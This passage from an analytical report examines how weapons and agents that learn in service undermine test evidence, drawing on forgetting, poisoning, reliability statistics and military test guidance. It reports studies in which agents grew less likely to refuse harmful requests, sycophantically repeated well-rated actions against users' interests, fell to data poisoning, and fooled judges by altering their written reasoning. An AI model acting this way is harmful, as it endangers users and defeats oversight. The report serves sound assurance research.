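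Forgetting is avoidable in some settings. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, taught one robot arm six tasks in sequence, including plugging in a connector and hanging a packaged toothbrush on a hook. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the robot's software. As the robot practised the new task, the training penalised it for acting differently from the frozen copy in stored situations from earlier tasks. By the end, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. With every other method they tried, it lost at least one earlier skill, even when they mixed stored data from old tasks into the new training.

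That last result contrasts with *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), which found that mixing in old data worked very well. It tested large models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. On one set of simulated tasks, two such models' success rates on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 and 75 percentage points when they trained only on new ones. When the training included a fifth of the old data, the average loss was close to zero. Li and colleagues used a much smaller model and learning by trial and error, which may explain the difference. A weapon designer may therefore find that a remedy proven on one model fails on another.

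It is also hard to predict which skills a system will forget. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody has yet quantified how forgetting in systems that learn by trial and error depends on the similarity between tasks. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) identifies one dangerous case, a new task that looks like an old one but requires a different or even opposite action. Such cases are common in war. A drone might learn to ignore a type of truck in a valley where only farmers drive it, and then ignore the same truck towing a gun in the next valley.

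People can cause a similar loss through retraining. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that repeatedly tuning a weapon to one narrow setting can worsen its performance in others that its original training covered. But developers who retrain a weapon can repeat the old tests before they release the new version. If the weapon learns in service, the loss may stay hidden until somebody needs the old skill.

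### Learning the wrong lesson

The threshold rule can make a weapon less cautious, even though a failure counts twice as much as a success. If a fraction p of attacks succeeds, the average change in the threshold per attack is 0.02 − 0.03p, which is negative whenever p is above two thirds. A weapon in easy surroundings will therefore keep lowering its threshold and attacking more doubtful objects. If doubtful objects make worse targets, the threshold stops falling only when about a third of the attacks fail, a rate the designers never asked for but which follows from their two step sizes.

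The feedback is also lopsided, because an attack produces a report and a decision not to attack usually doesn't. The weapon may decide not to fire on a school bus a hundred times and learn nothing from it. Reports can also be false, which matters most for damage estimates, but the rule produces bad results even when every report is true.

Experiments show similar effects in software agents that learn through memory. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent build up a memory of strategies from ordinary software repairs. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before it had the memory and 54.4 per cent afterwards. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

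In a separate test with 40 hand-written cases, Shao and colleagues gave leading language models records of which past actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60 per cent of the cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the kind of action that had been rated well, against the interests of the people they were meant to serve. For example, a medical agent that had learned that reassurance pleased its users told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths.

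An agent can become less safe even when its memories contain nothing harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled agents' memories only with harmless tasks and kept the underlying models fixed. In a simulated household, the share of dangerous instructions the agents carried out rose from 21.2 to 29.0 per cent for GPT-4o and from 30.1 to 39.0 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When they replaced the memories with neutral text of the same length, the rates stayed near or below their starting levels, so the content of the memories caused the change. Safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

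Zhao and colleagues' explanation also applies to the invented weapon. The agents' memories recorded how to complete tasks but not when to refrain. Adding examples of refusal made the agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests. The agents were language models from 2025 or earlier. Unlike them, a guided bomb has no tendency to refuse that learning could weaken, so the results apply more directly to software that proposes targets to commanders, if it records which proposals they accepted.

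### When the enemy supplies the lessons

A decoy can fool a locked weapon without changing how it behaves afterwards. If the weapon learns, the effect may carry over into its next engagement. In the threshold example, an enemy who makes the first ten attacks fail, perhaps by protecting the vehicles with nets, raises the threshold to 1.00 and permanently disables the weapon. The enemy doesn't need access to the software, and all ten failure reports are true.

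Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, tested how much damage a weak attacker could do to image recognisers that learn in stages. The attacker could corrupt the pictures in one stage, for example by blurring them, but knew nothing about the model or the other stages. The corruption damaged both what a recogniser had learned before that stage and what it learned afterwards. The same corrupted pictures did not harm performance on the other classes of object when a recogniser learned everything at once.

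A long record of learning from clean data may offer a weapon little protection against poisoned data. In an experiment with a language model, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) started the poisoning at different points in training and found that roughly the same number of poisoned batches was enough for the attack to work each time. If weapons behave similarly, a thousand engagements that supply clean data will dilute the effect of a few poisoned ones less than planners might hope.

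Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a copy of the model before each stage, checking afterwards for an abnormal change, and restoring the copy if they find one. This gives a learning system something like version numbers. The approach depends on recognising a harmful update, which Hu and Duan (2026) prove is sometimes impossible in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. They study a large family of methods in which each update balances fitting the new data against staying close to the previous parameters. They assume a strong attacker who knows the current state of the model.

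If the attacker corrupts only a limited number of lessons, a defence that compares consecutive updates can catch the bad ones, however extreme, and the model still converges on good performance. It also converges if the attacker corrupts many lessons with limited, patternless noise. But if the attacker corrupts a constant share of all lessons and shifts the data in a consistent direction, in some cases no method in the family can guarantee convergence, because the corrupted data look statistically the same as a real change in the world.

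Frequent, patterned change is normal in war. A learning weapon should adapt when an army repaints its own vehicles, but not when the army repaints civilian lorries to mislead the weapon. Hu and Duan's result suggests that the weapon may be unable to distinguish these cases using only its own data. A human analyst with other intelligence, such as an intercepted order for paint, might be able to. This is a good argument for sending data home for retraining, although a hurried analyst can be fooled too.

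### What the mathematics rules out

People sometimes argue that self-modifying software is unpredictable as a matter of logic. They usually have in mind Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, such as "never gives the order to fire when the input is a hospital". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, then whether a program has it is undecidable, meaning that no general method can answer the question correctly for every possible program.

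A military therefore cannot build a checker that passes every safe rewrite a weapon might generate for its own code and rejects every unsafe one. But the theorem covers all possible programs, and a planner needs to know about only one. Engineers can often prove a property of a particular program, especially if they designed it with the proof in mind. If the last line of the invented weapon's code blocks every attack on an object scored below 0.75, and learning cannot alter that line or the scores, engineers can prove that the weapon will not attack the object scored at 0.70 even if they don't know where learning has moved the threshold.

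An imperfect checker is possible too, one that rejects every rewrite it fails to prove safe, including some that are safe. A real weapon also has limited memory and flies for a limited time, so its software can only pass through a finite number of states. In principle somebody could check them all, but a large program has far too many to check in practice. The case that learning is harder to forecast than an upgrade rests on history, feedback and the enemy, not on Rice's theorem, which applies just as much to locked software.

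Regret bounds are more encouraging. *Regret* is the difference between a learner's total losses and those of the best single fixed choice, picked with hindsight. Suppose a weapon chooses among N thresholds in each of T encounters, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. A standard method keeps the expected regret at or below √(T × ln N ÷ 2). With ten thresholds and 100 encounters, the weapon is expected to make at most about 11 more mistakes than the best fixed threshold. With 10,000 encounters, the limit is about 107, or roughly one extra mistake per hundred encounters.

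This guarantee applies to an average, and it holds even if the enemy chooses the sequence of targets in advance. Planners cannot use it to predict which encounters will go wrong, and all 11 extra mistakes could fall in the same town. The best fixed threshold may itself perform badly. The method also requires knowing after each encounter how all ten thresholds would have done, which a weapon cannot learn about objects it left alone. The bound covers losses as they are reported to the weapon, so false reports undermine it. A regret bound is almost useless for a loitering weapon that meets three possible targets in its only flight.

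### The case for letting a weapon learn

A locked weapon's software is predictable, but its effects also depend on the enemy. Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS satellite signals, is the best-documented recent example. In a 2014 operational test in Arizona, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, estimated the shell's reliability at 97 per cent, against a requirement of 90. That figure measures whether the shell worked, not how often it would hit against an enemy with jammers.

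In the war in Ukraine, Excalibur shells did well at first and then lost effectiveness as Russian forces adapted, according to two confidential Ukrainian reports described in a New York Times story carried by The Japan Times (2024). Kyiv Post reported that the research covered nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August, and the cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. Patt told Congress of a steeper fall, from 70 to 6 per cent in six weeks, and credited his battlefield examples to a researcher at a British defence institute.

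The exact size and speed of the fall are uncertain. Crews fired far fewer shells later in the study, and observers did not see many of them land, according to a Washington Post story in the Sun Journal. Kyiv Post suggests that wrong target coordinates or skipped steps in programming the shells may also have contributed, and some guided shells that did not use GPS became less effective too. Jamming still looks like the main cause, because the Ukrainian assessments attributed the fall to it and other GPS-guided weapons became less effective at about the same time.

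If each shell hits or misses independently, a gunner needs 3 shells for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit when the hit rate is 55 per cent, and 38 when it is 6 per cent. A planner who relied on January's figures in August would have badly misjudged how many shells were needed, even though nobody had changed the weapon's software.

The strongest argument in favour of learning is that it can make a weapon's effects easier to forecast, even as its actions become harder to forecast. Suppose a shell could detect that its satellite signal was false, try other ways of finding its position and remember which worked. Its methods might change every week while its hit rate stayed between 45 and 60 per cent. Its actions would be harder to forecast than those of the Excalibur shell, but its effects would be much easier to forecast. The adaptive bomb controller involves the same trade-off on a smaller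 scale.

No public evidence shows a weapon learning to overcome jamming, and there are physical obstacles. An artillery shell flies once, so it would have to transmit what it learned to the next shell before impact. It would also need a second source of position data, because learning cannot recover a missing signal. Adaptive steering doesn't help either, because a JDAM bomb with a false satellite position will steer accurately to the wrong place. Learning also cannot give a weapon new hardware, such as a target seeker. *EXCALIBUR HTK variant passes key seeker test* (Molinelli, 2025) reports progress on an Excalibur shell with its own seeker, meant mainly for moving or imprecisely located targets.

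A human-made upgrade restored much of the JDAM bomb's effect in Ukraine without any in-service learning, though the gain was not permanent. According to the Sun Journal, the bombs arrived in February 2023 and their success rate dropped within weeks, with misses of between 65 feet and about three-quarters of a mile. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved systems in May. Russia strengthened its jamming over the summer, and hit rates reached a low in July, but they were above 60 per cent for much of the year.

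Patt's testimony also supports having people make rapid changes. He said that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones were about 50 per cent effective, while units that depended on companies struggled to reach 20 per cent. The comparison is rough, since units with programmers may also have had better crews or easier targets. He also said that a new weapon stays at its peak for about two weeks before countermeasures appear. If that is typical, a team that releases a tested version every few days can keep up with much of what the enemy does.

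Some enemy changes come faster, such as a new radar signal in mid-flight or a missile manoeuvre that defenders have not seen before. TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* describes the much-upgraded Patriot system again struggling against an opponent that has changed. When a weapon has to adapt within minutes, people have no time to release a new version, so the military must either let the weapon learn in service or accept that it may stop working.

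Learning in service also makes failures harder to diagnose, which a hit rate does not measure. When Excalibur began to miss, investigators could compare jamming, bad coordinates and crew errors, knowing that the shell's software had not changed. With a learning shell, they would have had to work out whether the enemy had changed, the shell had changed, or the shell had changed in response to the enemy. They would also have found it harder to tell whether last month's figures still applied.

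The table compares the three ways of changing a weapon. The entries for in-service learning are based mainly on calculations and evidence from robots and software agents, while those for upgrades are based on weapons used in war.

| | Conventional upgrade | Retraining loop | In-service learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the change | A written requirement | New data from the field | The weapon's own experience |
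| Who releases it | People, as a numbered version | People, as a new locked version | Nobody |
| What people can test first | The finished version | The finished version, often in a hurry | The starting state and the learning rule |
| Speed | Days for a small change, years for a large one | Possibly days or weeks; public evidence is thin | Seconds to weeks |
| Differences within a fleet | A few versions, which records can identify | More versions, which change more often | Possibly every weapon, unless they share what they learn |
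| Loss of old skills | Regression tests can reveal it | Developers can mix in old data and repeat old tests | May stay hidden until somebody needs the skill |
| Misleading data from the enemy | Can influence what people ask for | Can enter training, but analysts may filter them out | Can change behaviour before anyone looks |
| When the enemy adapts | Effect may fall until the next version arrives | Effect may fall for a shorter time | Effect may recover during the mission, if sensors and feedback are good enough |

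## How much test evidence survives a change?

By default, no test evidence survives a change. A test result describes one version of a weapon under the conditions of the test, and a changed weapon is a different version. Old results still count if engineers can show that the change did not affect the tested behaviour, or that it made the weapon at most slightly worse. They can often show this for a conventional upgrade, but it is much harder when a weapon learns in service, and a weapon that changes after every engagement may never build up a test record. The evidence for these conclusions is mostly calculation, along with research on cars and ordinary software, and little of it comes from weapons.

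### One version under stated conditions

Excalibur was 97 per cent reliable in the Arizona test, but a different shell, place or definition of success could have produced a different figure.

The conditions of use can change even when the weapon doesn't. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to destroy static targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Planners could not have inferred its hit rate against moving vehicles from tests against buildings.

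Machine learning makes it harder to reason from tested conditions to untested ones. If gunners fire a shell with the barrel at 10 and at 20 degrees, an engineer can use physics to estimate its range at 15. The Department of Defense's research and engineering office points out that machine learning has no underlying theory that would let testers fill in such gaps. A recogniser that finds a tank at noon and at dusk may miss it at four in the afternoon. Testers also cannot try every situation. The guidebook puts the number of possible combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions in the billions or trillions.

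### What a clean record supports

Suppose a weapon fails in a share p of its uses, and testers have decided beforehand what counts as a failure, such as attacking the wrong object. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is 5 per cent or less, testers who see n clean trials can rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the *zero-failure rule*:

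n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives 58.4, so testers need 59 clean trials to support a rate below 5 per cent. They need 299 to support a rate below 1 per cent and 2,995 for one below 0.1 per cent. If one trial fails, they need 93 trials in total to support a rate below 5 per cent and 473 for one below 1 per cent.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. If testers run 59 trials over ten days, and fog or a badly set sensor makes all the trials on any one day succeed or fail together, they have only ten independent results. Those support a failure rate below 26 per cent, not 5 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this with conservative Bayesian methods, which combine the test results with the least favourable assumptions consistent with what the assessors believe.

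### Starting again from zero

After a change, testers have to start counting trials again unless they have an argument for including the old ones. Suppose version 4.2 of a missile's software completed 299 trials without a failure, and testers have time for only 30 with version 4.3. If all 30 succeed, they support a failure rate below 9.5 per cent. Version 4.3 may well be better than 4.2, but the testers cannot show it from 30 trials.

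If a new model is released every week, testers would need to run 299 trials a week, or more than 15,000 a year, to keep supporting the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The trials have to start again even if the model is retrained on the same data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI systems, warns that training partly depends on chance, so several runs on identical data may produce different models.

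A weapon that learns after every engagement completes at most one trial per version. One trial without a failure supports only the claim that the version tested fails less than 95 per cent of the time.

Testing of ordinary software is less strict. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), an interview study of people who work in certification, found that vendors and evaluators negotiate how much old evidence to reuse, arguing over how large the change is and how long ago the last evaluation took place. For minor changes, some of those interviewed reuse as much as they can. The study also found that certification as currently practised is incompatible with frequent releases, which suggests that a weapon that updates weekly would be hard to certify.

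### Limiting the damage from each change

The old trials keep some value if engineers can put a limit on how much worse each change could make the weapon. If the failure rate starts below p₀ and no update can raise it by more than d, then after k updates

failure rate < p₀ + k × d

Suppose 299 clean trials support an initial failure rate below 1 per cent, and each update can add at most 0.5 percentage points to that rate. The bound rises to 1.5 per cent after one update and 5 per cent after eight. Just 59 clean trials of the updated weapon would support the same 5 per cent bound.

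A weapon that updates once a month reaches this point in eight months, and one that learns after every engagement reaches it in eight engagements. Keeping the failure rate below 5 per cent for 1,000 updates would mean limiting the increase from each update to 0.004 percentage points. These are worst cases. Most updates probably improve a weapon, and its real failure rate may never approach the bound, but planners cannot establish that from the old trials.

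A limit of half a point is hard to justify. One possible justification comes from the structure of the software. If a change cannot affect some part of a program, the tests of that part still hold. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) describes established methods that trace what each test depends on and rerun only the tests that a change could affect. Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposes attaching a version number and a list of inputs to each piece of safety evidence, so that a computer can find the evidence a change has made out of date. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give a formal procedure for identifying which claims in a safety argument are still supported after the system evolves. Reusing test results saves the most when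 repeating a test would mean taking the system back to a physical test site.

These methods suit a weapon whose fuze and recogniser are separate. If only the recogniser learns, the tests of the fuze remain valid. The methods help much less within the recogniser, because almost any parameter in a neural network can affect almost any output, so a small change puts all of the recogniser's tests in doubt.

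Engineers could also restrict what learning is able to change and then test the extremes. Suppose the invented weapon from earlier, which attacks objects scored above a threshold, has software that keeps the threshold between 0.75 and 0.85. At 0.75, the weapon would attack everything it attacks at a higher threshold. So if it attacks nothing wrongly in 299 trials at 0.75, those trials support a rate of wrongful attacks below 1 per cent at every permitted threshold. Wrongly holding fire becomes more common as the threshold rises, so testers would need another 299 trials at 0.85. The 598 trials together would cover every version that learning could produce. This works only because learning moves a single number up or down, whereas a network with a million adjustable parameters has no such pair of extremes to test.

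A more general approach is differential testing, which the manual lists among its methods. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same recorded sensor data and compare what they do. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two act differently, so the failure rate can rise by no more than the share of cases in which they differ. Engineers can measure that share without knowing the right answer in each case. If 598 independent recordings show no differences, the zero-failure rule supports the conclusion that any rise is below 0.5 percentage points. A computer could run them in minutes.

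The recordings have to resemble what the weapon will meet next, which is least likely when it has changed in response to a new enemy tactic. Recordings also don't change with the weapon's actions, so if the new version turns left where the old one turned right, they don't show what it would have seen on the left. The method also penalises useful learning. An update that improves one decision in ten would add ten percentage points to the bound, because the comparison counts all differences, including improvements.

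Comparing the current version directly with the one that passed its tests is also safer than comparing each version with the one before. If each of eight comparisons has a 5 per cent chance of misleading the engineers, the chance that at least one misleads them could be as high as 40 per cent.

### Trusting that the new version is no worse

People often reuse old evidence because they believe that a change has done no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies this belief for a self-driving vehicle that moves to a new operating context. It combines the assessors' confidence that the vehicle will be no worse there with the old driving record, then calculates the lowest confidence in the vehicle's reliability that is consistent with both. A longer driving record raises this minimum, but by less and less as the record grows.

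For example, if engineers are 90 per cent sure that a new version is no worse than the old one, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the old test record is no guide to it. Unless they test the new version too, even a perfect old record could justify at most 90 per cent confidence in it. The study leaves changes to the software itself for future work, so it does not yet cover weapons that learn.

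The belief that a changed system is no worse than before is also less plausible when the system learns than when people upgrade it carefully. A military that assumed the robots were no worse after learning to stack cups would have missed how much of their skill with blocks they had lost.

A military may also want to use a weapon's combat record as evidence that it is reliable, which engineers call a proven-in-use argument. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) discuss what is required to move a product with a service history into a different environment. They insist that only the physical system running the software can fail, not the software itself. If they are right, a targeting program's clean record on one drone is evidence about the program running on that drone, and its reliability on another drone remains an open question.

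### How long drift stays hidden

If testing before use cannot keep up with a weapon's changes, a military can watch its results in the field. Suppose a weapon used to succeed in 90 per cent of engagements and its success rate drops to 80. Analysts want no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80 per cent chance of noticing the drop if it is real. With the usual normal approximation, the number of engagements they need is

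n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.842 from the chance of noticing a drop. Over 69 engagements, the weapon would fail about 14 times instead of 7, yet one such drop in five would still go unnoticed.

Smaller drops take much longer to find. Detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent takes about 253 engagements, whereas a collapse to 50 per cent would show after about eight. Field results therefore protect reasonably well against disaster but poorly against slow decline.

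The 69 engagements must also come from weapons that behave alike. A hundred drones running the same locked version might supply them in a day. If each drone has learned different things, pooling their results can hide one bad drone among 99 good ones. A single drone with three engagements a week would need 23 weeks to reach 69 on its own, and it would keep changing during that time.

The calculation also rests on other favourable assumptions. One is that the drop happens all at once. If success slides evenly from 90 to 80 per cent over the 69 engagements, the chance of noticing the drop falls to about 40 per cent. Another is that analysts know the original rate exactly. If they have to estimate it from trials, they need about 157 trials before the change and 157 engagements after it. They also need to know whether each engagement succeeded, which is often unclear for weeks after a strike.

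Monitoring a weapon's behaviour can reveal a change sooner than waiting for the results of its attacks. If a drone that used to attack one in ten of the vehicles it saw now attacks one in four, its operators have a reason to investigate, regardless of what it hit. They would still have to work out whether the drone or the enemy had changed.

### When the system is an agent

The broadest study of how change undermines military test evidence concerns software agents that help commanders, not weapons. In August 2026 Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organisations, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They asked what each practice assumes about the system being tested, identified eight assumptions, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

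| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | It puts together new actions as it works |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected systems and tools are known before fielding | Tools and other agents can join later |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small early differences can grow |
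| Evidence stays current until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes what it does while the version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It may reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other messages that nobody specified in advance |
| A person can supervise it | Its speed and changing behaviour leave less time and a poorer grasp of what it is doing |

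A hypothetical case from one paper shows how sampling can go wrong. An agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas and to reassign the unit protecting the main attack one hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "reassign a unit" could approve the agent after checking only the harmless move.

For weapons that change themselves, the assumption that evidence stays current matters most. In another of the invented cases, an agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. When the watch changes, the relieving officer inherits the picture, which mixes sensor detections with the agent's earlier inferences without marking which is which. Those inferences affect what the agent does next, and they did not exist when testers examined it. The software and version number are unchanged, so nobody has a reason to retest under current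 practice. The navy could freeze the agent's memory, but it would lose the continuity it wanted the agent for.

Richard and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in inferring the fielded system's behaviour from test results, even though the tests may have been careful and the results accurate. A military could complete every required step and still have little basis for expecting the agent to behave as it did in testing.

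They do not conclude that testing agents is pointless. The public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this system is safe for command and control", but narrower claims may be supportable if the methods mature:

- The agent is trustworthy for one limited role in a stated context.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe plan from the steps the agent takes, even if its final answer looks fine.
- Checks stop certain high-consequence actions before the agent carries them out.
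- The agent's results vary from run to run only within a measured range.

To establish that last claim, testers would run the same task many times with the model, tools and starting memory held fixed. Later behaviour outside the range of those results would suggest that the agent has changed. Testers could then vary the contents of its memory alone to find the entry responsible. They could also keep a frozen copy of the tested agent and feed it some of the live agent's inputs. This applies the earlier comparison of versions to memory instead of parameters.

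Each claim has difficulties. Developers of self-driving cars can define an operating context by roads, weather and speeds, but an enemy will try to push a military agent outside its stated context. Automated judges that read an agent's steps can also be manipulated. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false positives by up to 90 per cent. Testing agents separately may also be a poor guide to how they behave as a group. In another experiment they cite, an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

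The study's evidence has a large gap because it reached its conclusions about the eight assumptions mostly by reasoning about documents and the properties of agents, rather than by testing agents. Secret programmes may also have solved some of the problems. The study leaves out older kinds of machine learning, such as a typical target recogniser. Its argument about memory still applies to weapons, because the argument does not depend on what kind of model uses the memory. A drone that keeps a list of decoys can change until its test results no longer apply, just as the naval agent can.

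### What American and British guidance asks for

American guidance fits retraining loops fairly well. *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train a model, including during the tests themselves, and which regression tests must follow. Testers withhold a set of data from developers so that nobody can train a model to pass the tests. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. The manual also calls for testers to support timely detection of drift and a way to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

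The manual explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, and generative AI. It promises an update when test procedures for them mature. A weapon that learned from its own engagements or rewrote its own code would most likely use these methods, so the most detailed American procedures do not cover the hardest cases.

The 2025 guidebook, which is advisory, does address in-service learning, which it calls "dynamic learning". It says such learning is not yet widespread and warns that test results give "only a snapshot" of a system that learns this way. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, but testers would have to find out whether the vehicle now also avoids ordinary brown ground. The guidebook also warns that a system may forget its training for rare but important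 situations if they don't come up in its everyday work.

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends run-time monitors and continuous testing, including after a military has accepted the system. It also tells testers to evaluate how well a system adapts, not just how well it performs during a test. This advice is sensible, but the guidebook's discussion of dynamic learning does not address the hardest part, which is how many trials would be enough. The Department also counts failing to use dynamic learning as a risk, because an enemy may exploit a system that always responds in the same way.

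The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is Britain's main policy framework for adopting military AI safely. Its cover note calls for adopting AI "at pace" while assuring Parliament and the public that the military is doing so safely. Those aims are in tension if every new release has to be tested from scratch. Realistic live tests of adaptive systems are also neither practical nor affordable in the UK, which makes simulation more attractive.

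When its test evidence no longer applies, a military can use technical limits, such as setting expiry dates or releasing changes in stages. Whether it must retest or review a changed weapon is a legal question.

### What simulation can add

Simulated trials are cheaper than live ones. The American guidebook describes how computers could run a system's software through trillions of scenarios faster than real time. Testers can include situations too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a jammer failing as a civilian aircraft crosses the area, and replay the same situation after every update.

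Simulation also lets testers examine how a weapon learns. They can start 299 identical copies, put each through a different simulated year of engagements, and check whether any copy breaks a limit, for example by attacking an object scored below 0.75. If none does, the zero-failure rule supports the claim that fewer than 1 per cent of such weapons would break that limit within a year. Learning no longer restarts the count of trials, because each trial covers the full year and tests the weapon's starting state and learning rule, which both stay fixed.

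A million simulated trials without a failure support a failure rate below about three in a million, but only in the simulation. If one real encounter in fifty differs from its simulation in a way that changes the outcome, the real failure rate could still be 2 per cent, and another billion simulated trials would not reduce it. Testers need live trials to find out how often such differences occur. To support a rate below 2 per cent, they would need 149 live trials that all turn out as they did in simulation.

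The manual therefore tells testers to concentrate on how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its environment. For a locked weapon, a flaw in the simulator distorts the estimate of its performance. If a weapon learns partly in the simulator, the flaw can also affect how it behaves. For example, if simulated decoys never give off heat, a weapon may learn to treat every warm object as a real target.

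The hardest thing to simulate is an enemy who studies the weapon. Testers decide what the enemy does in the simulated year, and the weapon may perform well in all 299 service lives against an opponent that never tries anything new. A real enemy who discovers how the weapon learns can choose the sequence of encounters that misleads it most. Adding hostile human players to the simulation would help, but each of their games takes hours, so the trials would no longer be quick to run.

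## How does learning affect mission planning?

Standard performance figures go out of date as a weapon learns. Weapons that have learned the same lessons can also fail together, so sending more of them helps less than planners would usually calculate. Planners can compensate by mixing weapons with different learning histories, rehearsing with the exact version they will use, and leaving wider margins of time and space, though these measures have drawbacks. These conclusions come from targeting doctrine, calculation and faults in weapons that do not learn. No public exercise appears to have measured how well planners can predict the behaviour of a weapon that keeps learning.

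### From weapon choice to fallback

Suppose a planner has to destroy an air defence radar at 06:00 so that friendly aircraft can fly past it. The planner has cruise missiles that learn in service and share what they learn every night. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes how the American military plans such a strike.

Planners choose a weapon by comparing the target's weak points with what each available weapon can do. Their models estimate the weapon's effect from the target's size, shape and hardness, and the weapon's altitude, range and angle of fall. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that each estimate applies only to particular conditions and that fairly small variations can change it. Learning can cause such variations. If missiles have learned to dive at a shallower angle to avoid gunfire, estimates for a steep dive no longer apply, even if every missile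 still reaches its aim point.

Headquarters normally works from nominal performance figures, which may differ from the more current figures held by the firing unit. If the missiles learn every night, this gap may keep growing. Planners should also be wary of improvements that nobody has seen in combat. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) cites the naval writer Wayne Hughes, who found that people consistently overestimate weapons before using them in war.

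The number of missiles needed depends on the chance that each one destroys the radar. Analysts estimate the chance of arrival separately, because the damage estimate leaves it out. If a missile has an 87.5 per cent chance of arriving and an 80 per cent chance of destroying the radar once it arrives, its overall chance of destroying the radar is 70 per cent. Suppose the missiles learn to fly lower, which raises the chance of arrival to 95 per cent but brings them in at a worse angle, so that the chance of destroying the radar after arrival falls to 70 per cent. The overall chance then falls to 66.5 per cent, although someone who tracked only how many missiles got through would think they had improved.

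Learning can also disrupt a mission's timing. At 800 kilometres per hour, a missile launched at 05:30 covers a 400-kilometre route by 06:00. A jamming aircraft hides the strike from 05:55 to 06:05. If the missile has learned a safer route that is a fifth longer, it arrives at 06:06, after the jamming has stopped and when the friendly aircraft are already within the radar's range. The new route may also cross airspace that planners have assigned to helicopters or artillery.

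Rules of engagement are a commander's limits on when forces may attack and what they may attack. The planner's order might allow attacks only on air defence radars. If the missile's recogniser has learned to treat some harbour radars as air defence radars, the missile will attack objects the commander never meant to include, even though the order has not changed. This also affects the estimate of civilian harm.

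Planners usually prepare several options for each aim point, ranked by effectiveness. They might hold a second missile in reserve, or choose a safe place for the missile to crash if something goes wrong. A fallback proved useful in a 2020 test reported by AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. An F-16 released two experimental bombs that could communicate with each other. The bombs detected a GPS jammer, but ranked two other targets higher under rules a planner had loaded. Because someone had loaded the wrong software, the new target locations never reached the navigation system, and the bombs hit a location chosen in advance as a fail-safe. These bombs did not learn, but a learning weapon would need such a fallback even more, and learning would have to be unable to alter it.

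### Why extra weapons help less

The planner wants at least a 95 per cent chance of destroying the radar. Each missile succeeds with probability 0.7. If the missiles succeed or fail independently, three will all fail with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. The planner therefore sends three, which gives a 97.3 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

Now suppose the whole batch has learned from the same shared data, and nobody knows whether the lessons were good. There is an even chance that every missile now succeeds with probability 0.9 or that every missile succeeds with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but the chance of at least one success from three missiles is

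½ × (1 − 0.1³) + ½ × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.937

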